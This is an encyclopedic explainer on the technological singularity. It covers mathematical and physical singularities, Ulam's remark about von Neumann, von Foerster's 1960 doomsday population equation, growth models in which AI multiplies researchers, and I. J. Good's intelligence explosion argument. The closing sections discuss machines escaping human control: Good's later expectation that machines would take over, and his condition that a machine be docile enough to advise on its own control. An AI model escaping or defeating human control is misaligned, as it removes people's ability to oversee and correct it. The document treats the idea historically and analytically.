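# The technological singularity: what the term has meant since the 1960s

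## What a singularity is, and how the word was first applied to history

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human life afterward no longer resembles what came before. In the best-known version, people build machines more intelligent than themselves, and events then pass beyond human control or understanding. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea this name in the early 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in the 2000s. Writers have used the word for at least five ideas, and someone can accept one of them while rejecting most of the others: growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, machines that design better machines, a limit on what people can foresee, an ever faster pace of technology, and a change in the human organism or in humanity as a whole.

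The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2014), in *What is a singularity?*, put the number of definitions of the technological singularity at about 17 and complained that none of them had anything to do with an actual singularity. That is too harsh on the writers who did have an equation in mind. Identifying them requires a little mathematics and physics.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its size. Money at a fixed rate of interest, for example, keeps doubling in the same number of years because twice the money earns twice the interest. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size. When the quantity has doubled, it grows at twice the percentage rate, so the next doubling takes half as long.

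The table shows two quantities that start at 1. One doubles every 10 years. The other doubles after 10 years, then after 5 more, then after 2.5, and so on.

| Year | Exponential: doubles every 10 years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 19.375 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 19.98 | 4.0 | 1,024 |
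| 20 | 4 | no finite value |
| 30 | 8 | the growth has no continuation |

The infinitely many waiting times 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … add up to 20 years, so the hyperbolic quantity passes every finite level before year 20. It reaches 1,024 about a week before that date and a million about ten minutes before. The exponential quantity takes a century to reach 1,024 and two centuries to reach a million, and it never becomes infinite.

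The exponential quantity obeys dx/dt = kx, where x is its size, t is time and k is a constant. The hyperbolic quantity obeys dx/dt = kx², so x = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is the date when x becomes infinite. In the table, x = 20/(20 − t). The reciprocal, 1/x, provides a simple check for hyperbolic growth. Here it equals 1 − t/20, a straight line that falls to zero in year 20. The reciprocal of an exponential quantity also shrinks, but it never reaches zero.

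Growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. A quantity that grows as e^(t²) eventually outgrows every exponential, and its doubling time keeps shrinking, yet it has a finite value at every date. "Super-exponential" covers both kinds of growth, so evidence that growth is super-exponential is not by itself evidence that anything becomes infinite at a particular date.

### Poles, essential singularities and black holes

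A mathematical singularity is, roughly, a point at which a function is not well defined. The function 1/(T − t) has one at t = T. Its graph climbs ever more steeply beside a vertical line that it never touches, called a vertical asymptote. In complex analysis, which deals with functions of numbers that have a real and an imaginary part, mathematicians call such a point a pole. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Pole (of a function)* defines a pole as a point where the size of the function increases without bound as one approaches it.

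Poles are a fairly mild kind of singularity. Multiplying 1/(T − t) by (T − t) removes the infinity, and Hossenfelder explains that for poles in general, this kind of multiplication preserves much of the information in the original function. The formula also gives values after time T. In year 25, for example, 20/(20 − t) equals −4, although a count of people or machines cannot be negative.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Essential singular point*, defines an essential singularity as an isolated point at which the function has no limit, finite or infinite. The standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0. As z approaches zero from the positive side, the function grows without bound. From the negative side, it tends to zero. Along the imaginary axis, its absolute value stays at exactly 1 while its value moves round a circle faster and faster. Multiplying by a power of z cannot remove the singularity,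 because the expansion 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + … contains infinitely many negative powers. By a theorem of Casorati and Weierstrass, the function comes arbitrarily close to any given value in every region around the point, however small. Picard's theorem is stronger: within any such region the function takes every value infinitely often, with at most one exception, which for e^(1/z) is zero. Unlike distance from a pole, distance from an essential singularity is therefore no guide to how large the function is.

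Physicists give the word another meaning. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity, a singularity is a breakdown in spacetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), the most widely accepted definitions are based on paths through spacetime that come to an end. A traveller on such a path would run out of spacetime after a finite time by their own watch. In many cases the curvature of spacetime, which we experience as gravity, also grows without limit along the path.

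A black hole is a region from which nothing escapes, not even light. Its boundary is the event horizon, and the singularity lies inside. Writers on technology often treat the two as the same thing, which Hossenfelder objects to. Nothing special happens to a traveller who crosses the horizon, except that there is no way back. Some quantities in the equations become infinite at the horizon, but they correspond to nothing that anyone could measure. Prediction doesn't fail there either. People outside cannot see in, but anyone who enters can see what is inside before dying. The horizon is therefore a suitable metaphor for a point of no return or a limit on what an observer in a particular position can learn, while the singularity suits a place where the theory itself breaks down.

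### What physicists conclude from an infinity

Most physicists take a singularity as a sign that they have applied a theory beyond its limits. Peter Bergmann, quoted in *Adversus singularitates* (Romero 2012), held that a theory with unavoidable singularities "carries within itself the seeds of its own destruction". *Where Does General Relativity Break Down?* (Weatherall 2022) sets out the usual reasoning, that one can believe general relativity is approximately true without inferring that truly singular behaviour is physically possible. Where general relativity gives a singularity, an adequate description needs another theory, most likely a quantum theory of gravity.

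The agreement is not complete. In *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities*, Crowther and De Haro (2021) note that some prominent philosophers have tried to make precise the sense in which general relativity "breaks down" and have found nothing that shows it is incomplete. Crowther and De Haro side with the physicists on the two most common kinds of singularity. They find four attitudes in the physics literature: some physicists expect existing theory to remove a given singularity, some leave its removal to quantum gravity, some see good reason to keep it, and some think it unimportant.

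Fluids offer a more familiar and recent example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a solution could "blow up", or develop a singularity in finite time. On September 8, 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had found such a singularity in three dimensions, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved blow-up for the unforced equations, in which nothing outside the fluid pushes on it. Tao (2026) describes the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. These are literal singularities, but they don't imply that water can move infinitely fast, because the equations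 treat water as continuous when it consists of molecules, and that treatment stops being accurate before the speed becomes infinite.

The same caution applies to growth curves. In a comment below Hossenfelder's article, a reader who signed as Xerxes defended the technological use of the word. Xerxes argued that better tools speed up the making of the next tools, and that an equation for this process can diverge at a finite date. Since technology cannot become infinite, the divergence marks the point where the theory of progress breaks down, much as the centre of a black hole marks a limit of general relativity. Hossenfelder replied that a theory of progress that diverges has left the range in which it applies. Both took the infinity as a sign that the theory had failed, but they disagreed about the word. If a curve fitted to real data reaches infinity in a given year, it must fail before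 that year. How and when it will fail can't be determined from the mathematics. Growth may level off gently or collapse, or some factor that the modeller left out may take over, and this could happen decades before the predicted date.

### Ulam's obituary of von Neumann

The word was first applied to human history in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. He died on February 8, 1957. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos and a friend of 25 years, wrote the obituary for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, which printed it in 1958. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam recalled a conversation that "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in the way people live. He wrote that these give "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history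 of the race" (meaning the human race), beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

Ulam described the conversation only in that sentence, without giving its date or naming the people in it. He put quotation marks around von Neumann's remark in the sentence before but not around this one, so the phrase "essential singularity" may be von Neumann's or Ulam's. The sentence already appeared, almost word for word, in the draft that Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on December 30, 1957, with an apology for having written in haste. Oppenheimer answered that he would not change a word.

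Later writers have been less careful with the sentence. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, points out that an article attributed it to von Neumann himself and dated it 1958, a year after his death. The article also listed it among quotations about AI, which is misleading because the sentence mentions neither artificial intelligence nor minds greater than human ones. Vinge remarked in 2001 that von Neumann's notion was not quite the same as his own.

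Just before this remark, Ulam described von Neumann's worry that civilisation might cease to value abstract science. "The interests of humanity may change," von Neumann had said, and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future." In that context, the singularity looks instead like a break in what people do and care about. Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, interprets it more darkly, as an event that no one can predict from what came before, and perhaps as another name for doomsday.

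Hossenfelder thinks Ulam meant "essential singularity" in the technical sense, and reads the phrase as a statement about prediction. Her example is the function e^(−1/x). As x falls towards zero, the function and all its derivatives also go to zero, so a mathematician at that point has nothing from which to calculate what comes next. The next page of the obituary gives her reading some support. There Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is the standard way of extending a function beyond the region where it is first known, and it cannot be carried through an essential singularity. Ulam was plainly willing to borrow from complex analysis when he wrote about forecasting. Von Neumann had worked since the start of the Second World War on fluid flow and shock waves, where literal singularities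 are common.

But "essential" is also an ordinary English word for "fundamental", and "some essential singularity" reads naturally that way. In the technical sense, "pole" would also describe ever accelerating progress towards infinity better than "essential singularity" does. The technical reading is attractive, but one sentence is too little evidence to decide between the two.

### What worried von Neumann in 1955

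Von Neumann wrote about the subject himself in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), a *Fortune* essay about the following 25 years that described a crisis already maturing. He argued that human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most activities, so faster technology had mostly extended the area those activities covered rather than shortened the time they took. States and markets grew, and their expansion absorbed the strain while there was room, but by the middle of the twentieth century the room was running out. Nuclear weapons made even the largest countries too small to be safe, and a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could devise an answer.

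Von Neumann expected other technologies to add to the pressure. He thought people would probably be able to control the climate within a few decades, which would tie every nation's affairs to every other's and lend itself to use in war. He also expected automated machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes to take over industrial control and planning, though he did not suggest that they would outthink people. He saw no use in banning dangerous inventions, because the useful and harmful ones were too closely related to separate. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and he recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence.

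Like Ulam's sentence, the essay describes acceleration and holds that nobody can work out its social effects in advance. But it does not contain the word "singularity", and its argument rests on the earth's finite size, not on any quantity going to infinity. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a talk from the same years, von Neumann described exponential growth. He said the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, about a thousandfold in a decade. Growth with a constant doubling time does not single out any particular date. He also thought that humanity would probably come through, "after varying amounts of trouble". If he and his friends discussed this sort of thing, then what "could not continue" may have been a world of small sovereign states with room to spare. That is a guess, but it is closer to his published views than a forecast of superhuman machines.

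Ulam's sentence is loose enough for almost anyone to cite it as a forerunner of their own idea, and many have. These writers differ in what they expect to grow or change, which may be technology, the size of a population or the human organism, and in whether their claim is about speed, infinity, foresight or kind. Each type of claim needs its own evidence. A claim about speed needs doubling times that actually shrink. A claim about infinity needs an equation that reaches infinity at a finite date, such as the one Heinz von Foerster published for world population in 1960. A claim about foresight needs a reason why forecasting should fail then, after working tolerably well before, and a claim about kind needs something new that no amount of growth on the old scale would produce. Ulam's sentence is about changes in technology and the human way of life. It begins with a claim about speed and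 ends with one about kind, and whether it also concerns foresight depends on what he meant by "essential".

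## Population growth that points to infinity: von Foerster's 1960 equation and its successors

In November 1960, *Science* published an equation in which world population reaches infinity late in 2026. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote the paper, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, with his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They wrote of an "interesting singularity" at that date, using the word in its mathematical sense because the number of people becomes infinite, and their argument did not involve machines.

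### Coalitions against nature

In the simplest population model, every member has the same fixed chance of reproducing and of dying. The difference between the birth rate and the death rate, which von Foerster and his colleagues called productivity, then stays constant, and the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually add an effect of crowding. As numbers rise, animals compete harder for food and predators find them more easily, so productivity falls and the population levels off. The resulting S-shaped curve, called the logistic curve, fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes fairly well.

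The three authors thought this was the wrong model for people. Creatures that cannot communicate compete in something close to a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss. People can form coalitions because they can communicate. If these coalitions eventually include everybody, a game theorist can treat the whole population as "a single person" in a two-player game against nature. Extra members make that player stronger, so productivity should rise with numbers instead of falling. The only support they gave for this idea was the growth of societies and cities and the spread of mass communication. The real test was whether an equation built on it would fit the population figures.

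### From the assumption to a date

The authors assumed that productivity a depends on the number of people N as a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to find from the data. The population then grows at the rate

dN/dt = aN = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

Dividing by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(T − t),

where T is a constant of integration. The left side shrinks along a straight line and reaches zero at time T. Solving for N gives

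N = K/(T − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

With k = 1, productivity is proportional to population and the growth is hyperbolic.

To find the constants, von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out figures that looked like copies of one another. A least-squares fit gave T = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. They had introduced productivity as a "weak function" of population, but a k of 0.99 makes it almost exactly proportional. The doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k))(T − t), or about half the time left until T, so in 1960 it was 34 years.

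The authors calculated that, with the figures available in their day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also extended the formula into the past, for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

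Von Foerster and his colleagues accepted the optimists' view that technology would keep feeding everyone. Instead of starving, they wrote, people "will be squeezed to death". With the paper's figure for the earth's land area, the formula leaves at least one square metre per person until about eleven hours before the moment when it predicts an infinite population.

### How seriously von Foerster meant it

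November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen called the date a joke in a Newsweek interview and pointed to the error of five and a half years either way (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The figure 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but the error is too large for it to identify the month, let alone the day.

The historian Alan MacEachern, who has been through von Foerster's papers, relates in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and that in an earlier plan for the article humanity was to "choke" to death rather than be squeezed. Von Foerster kept a straight face in public, but he was fooled himself when *Science* sent him a letter it planned to print about the article. He wrote a withering rebuttal, learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke, and hurried to revise his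 answer. He never wrote about human population again.

The joke had a serious purpose. Time magazine told its readers in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity and was using it to draw attention to the trouble ahead for any population whose growth keeps accelerating. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, which would hold the birth rate down to the death rate. It mentions heavy taxes on families with more than two children. (Von Foerster had three, as Time noted.)

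Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) that it was meant to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. That fits von Foerster's work in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. It is harder to find in von Foerster's paper, which concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations. The paper does explicitly call for birth control, and this is probably the part he meant most.

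### The curve and the census

The table compares the fitted formula with later estimates of world population.

| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth required by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |

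For more than 30 years, the world had slightly more people than the formula gave. MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula only began to lose accuracy around 1993, halfway to doomsday. That is right about the totals, but the growth rate had left the curve much earlier. It peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and has fallen since, whereas under the formula it should have risen every year. The totals hid this break for about a generation because the fast growth of the 1960s and early 1970s had put the actual population ahead of the curve, which took another two decades to catch up.

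By November 13, 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts growth for the year at 0.83%.

Even if parents had gone on wanting large families, human biology would have kept the population from following the formula much longer. From about 2002 the formula requires growth of more than 4% a year, and hardly any country has sustained that rate from births alone.

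### The demographic transition

Parents came to want smaller families. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, and population growth speeds up because more children survive. Birth rates fall later, as people move to cities, stay in school longer and gain access to contraception, and growth slows again. In 1960 much of the world was between these two stages, which explains why population at first exceeded even the doomsday curve.

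Cohen, quoted in Gibbs, says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is a little unfair, because von Foerster and his colleagues ended their paper by calling for smaller families. But they thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", and they set the target at just over two children per family. The IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, which draws on the United Nations' 2024 revision of its projections, reports that global fertility fell from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3. The world came close to the target without a peoplo-stat, although some governments, above all China's, used coercion.

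Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that higher living standards would speed up population growth by increasing the number of surviving children per person. That assumption failed in rich countries, where the number has fallen as living standards rose.

Population is still rising because so many people are now of an age to have children. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026). In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they write that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. They fitted a model to 236 countries since 1950 and found country-specific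 trends that were still falling in 219 of them and levelling off in none. A recovery is possible, but Geruso and Spears (2026) found in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not rebounded.

### Why population and technology might drive each other

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave a better explanation for the hyperbola than coalitions against nature, by combining two familiar assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that people multiply until they have used up what their technology can produce, so population rises in step with technology. The second is that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an invention without using it up. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population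 twice as large improves its technology at twice the percentage rate. Since population rises in step with technology, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. This gives dN/dt = cN², where c is a constant, which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. According to DeLong (1998), Kremer found growth roughly proportional to population up to 1950. He also compared societies that lost contact when the sea rose at the end of the last ice age. The Old World had the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and their technology ranked in the same order by the time European ships reconnected them. This is a neat test because the separation was an accident of geography, but it has only a handful of cases, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals suitable for farming.

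Kremer's figures fit the details of von Foerster's curve less closely. DeLong lists them as 170 million people in the year 1, 265 million in 1000, 425 million in 1500 and 720 million in 1750. The 1960 formula gives 95, 187, 362 and 684 million for the same years. The proportional gap narrows steadily, so on these estimates population grew more slowly than the formula implies for most of the last two thousand years.

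In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) plotted the reciprocal of newer population data against time to check for hyperbolic growth. He finds plain exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. Growth then gradually became super-exponential, and around 1700 it roughly quadrupled in speed, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The data follow a hyperbola like von Foerster's only from then until about 2000, and the curve fitted to that period reaches infinity in 2030.

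That is close to 2026, but the match is only weak evidence for the date because the date and the exponent k trade off against each other in the fit. Yakovenko cites Johansen and Sornette, who tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. In an anonymous tutorial, *End of the world in 2026?*, a date of 2100 and k = 1.17 give a reasonably good fit.

Yakovenko also proposes a formula that replaces the infinity with a peak, N = C/√((T − t)² + τ²), where C is a constant, T is 2030 and τ is 32 years. Far from 2030 it behaves like the hyperbola, but near 2030 it levels off, peaking at 8.23 billion before falling to 5.82 billion by 2062. The formula fits past data well, but its forecast already looks wrong. For 2026 it gives growth of about 0.4%, half the rate in the UN projections. (Yakovenko uses World Bank totals, which run slightly lower than the UN's,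 but not by enough to explain the difference.) The formula is also symmetrical around 2030, so the steep fall afterward is the earlier rise in reverse and isn't based on any information about births or deaths. Even Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who project an early peak, show population still rising in the 2050s.

### From people to the whole economy

Once people have fewer children as they get richer, extra output raises incomes instead of population. Economic growth could then, in principle, keep accelerating after population growth had stopped accelerating. Economists have looked for this acceleration in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

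Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought a series of exponential stretches described the history better than a hyperbola. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits two million years of world product with three such modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson took this as a weak hint that another mode might begin within the next century, with a doubling time of days instead of years. The world economy now takes roughly 15 to 20 years to double, so a hundredfold speed-up would cut that to about two months. In this model, output becomes infinite at a finite date only if the modes continue without end.

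David Roodman went back to the hyperbola in 2020, in a study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. His model adds random shocks to a growth rate that can rise with the size of the economy, so it produces a range of possible paths instead of a single curve. When he fitted it to gross world product since 10,000 BCE, nearly all the paths eventually went to infinity, with 2047 as the median date. He took the result as evidence that the world economy is not naturally stable, though he did not expect infinite output. Recent growth has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, but says nobody can be sure whether this one will.

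### What the ancient figures can support

All these curves depend on estimates of how many people lived in ancient times and what they produced. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that the figures for most of history are too close to guesswork to support a hyperbola. He thought they fit just as well with long periods of roughly steady growth and two separate jumps, one with farming and one with industry.

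The studies' sources also overlap. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the origins of the two main data series. The economic historian Angus Maddison's series drew heavily on a 1978 population atlas by McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. Brad De Long's series, a modified version of which Hanson used, combines Kremer's population estimates with Maddison's income figures for recent centuries. Papers that find the same pattern in the distant past may therefore be relying on the same few guesses.

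Better statistics would not fully solve this, because the rival shapes are similar. In Hanson's staircase, output grows a few hundredfold and the growth rate then jumps a hundredfold. On a hyperbola, output that has grown 300-fold grows at 300 times the percentage rate. The growth rate therefore rises with output at nearly the same overall slope in both. They differ mainly in whether growth sped up between the jumps, where the data are worst. Replying to Garfinkel, Roodman conceded that the data are bad enough to leave some doubt about whether fancy mathematics adds much to verbal argument.

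Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the Industrial Revolution, and asks whether this came from continuous acceleration or from a new mode of growth. The answer affects what one expects next. If the acceleration was continuous, the slowdown since the 1960s needs explaining, whereas if history consists of separate modes, a further speed-up needs its own cause, as important as farming or industry. The modern estimates are good enough to establish that growth became much faster, but not to settle which account is right.

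### Turning money into researchers

In 2019, the blogger Scott Alexander used von Foerster's equation to explain why the economic singularity had not arrived. He credited most of the good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In this account, a loop drove growth for most of history: more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output. The loop weakened when the economy began to grow faster than people could reproduce, and it broke when they chose to have fewer children. Machines took over much of the work that extra people would have done, but "tractors can't invent things". Around 1960, the world economy's doubling time stopped shrinking.

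AI could restore the feedback between economic growth and research. If computers can do research, a richer society can buy more of them instead of waiting 20 years for new researchers to grow up. More research then raises output, and some of that output pays for more computers. In Alexander's version, the machines must be able to replace researchers, and their number must grow with the economy, but they don't need to be much more intelligent than people. This differs from the argument about machines that design ever more intelligent machines, although the two processes can work together.

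The argument depends on technology needing more and more researchers, and some of the evidence on falling populations does not support it. In *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Straus reports research by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott in which lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. That is reassuring for countries with few births, but a country can import ideas from others, so comparing countries is a poor test of what happens when the whole world has fewer inventors.

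Many growth economists think steady technological progress requires a growing number of researchers, because ideas get harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets the growth rate of technology equal to 0.75 times the growth rate of researchers, divided by 2.4. The 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and the 2.4 for the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. On an estimate the paper calls conservative, fast growth in AI researchers would multiply the level of technology by about 50 in a decade, an increase that would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

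According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. More efficient software would raise the number further on the same computers, which is why *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes efficiency gains as "population growth for AI labor".

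### Economists' tests and the tasks left over

Tom Davidson, in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, defined explosive growth as growth of the world economy above 30% a year. He found that standard models typically predict it once machines can replace workers very effectively. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, had already modeled the effects of such automation. If machines do every task in production, output depends only on technology and capital, and part of each year's output becomes more machines. If technology also improves at a steady rate, the economy grows faster every year but remains finite at every date, so its growth is super-exponential without a mathematical singularity. If machines also do the research, output in the equations can become infinite at a finite date.

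The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results depend on the exact value of α, which measures how much output rises when capital does. If α is 1, doubling capital doubles output and growth can continue. If α is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually slow growth, and if it is higher, growth becomes hyperbolic. Nobody can know in advance that α will be at least 1 in an automated economy, so this is a good objection to any claim of infinite growth, but a weaker one to claims of a long burst of fast growth. If capital doesn't wear out, a fixed share of output goes into new capital, and α is 0.9, capital has to grow about a thousandfold before its growth rate falls by half.

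William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching growth explosion in economic data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015. He reasoned that if information technology could easily replace other inputs, productivity growth should speed up and capital should take a rising share of income. Most of the signs were missing or too weak, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His figures show that computers had not restarted the loop by the 2010s, but they don't rule out AI doing so, because they come from before machines could do much research.

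The more lasting difficulty is the work that machines can't do. Aghion, Jones and Jones stressed that if some essential tasks still need people, those tasks hold back everything else, however cheap the rest becomes. A laboratory with unlimited free analysis still has to wait for its experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives an upper limit for research, even with unlimited computing power, of L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where L is the human workforce, α here stands for the share of tasks that machines can do, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. With σ = 0.5, research capacity can rise at most a hundredfold if machines do 90% of the tasks, and ten-thousandfold if they do 99%. Research capacity could therefore expand enormously, but not to infinity, while a few tasks still need people.

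## The intelligence explosion: I. J. Good's argument and the objections to its premises

In the economists' models, AI restarts the old feedback loop by adding researchers, who need not be more intelligent than people. In the early 1960s, the British statistician I. J. Good had made the bolder proposal that a machine more intelligent than people would design one more intelligent than itself, which would do the same in turn. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Many later writers use "the singularity" to mean this explosion.

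### Good's paper

Good was born in London in 1916, the son of a watchmaker who had emigrated from Poland. The filmmaker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Britain's chess champion recruited Good to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Good worked there as a statistician with Alan Turing, and the two played chess and discussed intelligent machines. In June 1959 he gave a lecture at IBM on early artificial neural networks, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Talks in October 1962 and January 1963 led to the paper that made him famous in this field, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

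The argument takes up a few paragraphs near the beginning. Most of the paper is a theory of how brains store meaning, which Good built on the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons form groups that fire together. Good argued that the brain stores what a sentence means, instead of its wording, because this takes far fewer links. If there were a hundred ways to state every fact, a brain that stored each wording separately would need 10,000 links between two facts, while a brain that stored meanings would need one. He thought a machine would have to handle meanings for the same reason. It would probably be a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, and people would teach it by reward and punishment, much as they teach a child. Companies build AI systems in a fairly similar way today, though without the miniature radio transmitters that Good proposed for connecting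 the neurons.

Good did not number his steps, but the argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines could design better ones still, and the process would repeat.
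5. The machines would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The definition in step 1 is so demanding that step 3 follows almost immediately. But defining such a machine doesn't prove that anyone will build it. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related complaint in a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. According to The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, he compared the idea to an ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God.

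Good gave a weak reason to expect an ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent at double the cost, but he offered no calculation to support that figure.

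Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He gave no date at which intelligence would become infinite and no rate at which it would grow. His six steps allow each generation of machines to take an hour or a century. His argument also doesn't use the word "singularity", and Barrat says that Good never used it for this idea.

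### What Good thought was at stake

The paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good offered little defense of this beyond suggesting that the machines might solve the problems that "microbes and men" had created. Starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, he valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that the value could be positive or negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant.

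By 1998 Good had come to expect the bad outcome. That year he wrote a third-person note about his life for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. Barrat, who was given a copy by Good's long-time assistant, quotes it. Good now suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, so few people knew he had changed his mind.

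Quotations of the 1965 argument often leave out the condition that the machine be docile. This condition deserves more attention because it is close to circular. People would have to know that the machine was docile before they could trust its advice on how to control it.

### Chalmers fills in the steps

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. He distinguished three levels of intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and AI++ soon after that. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

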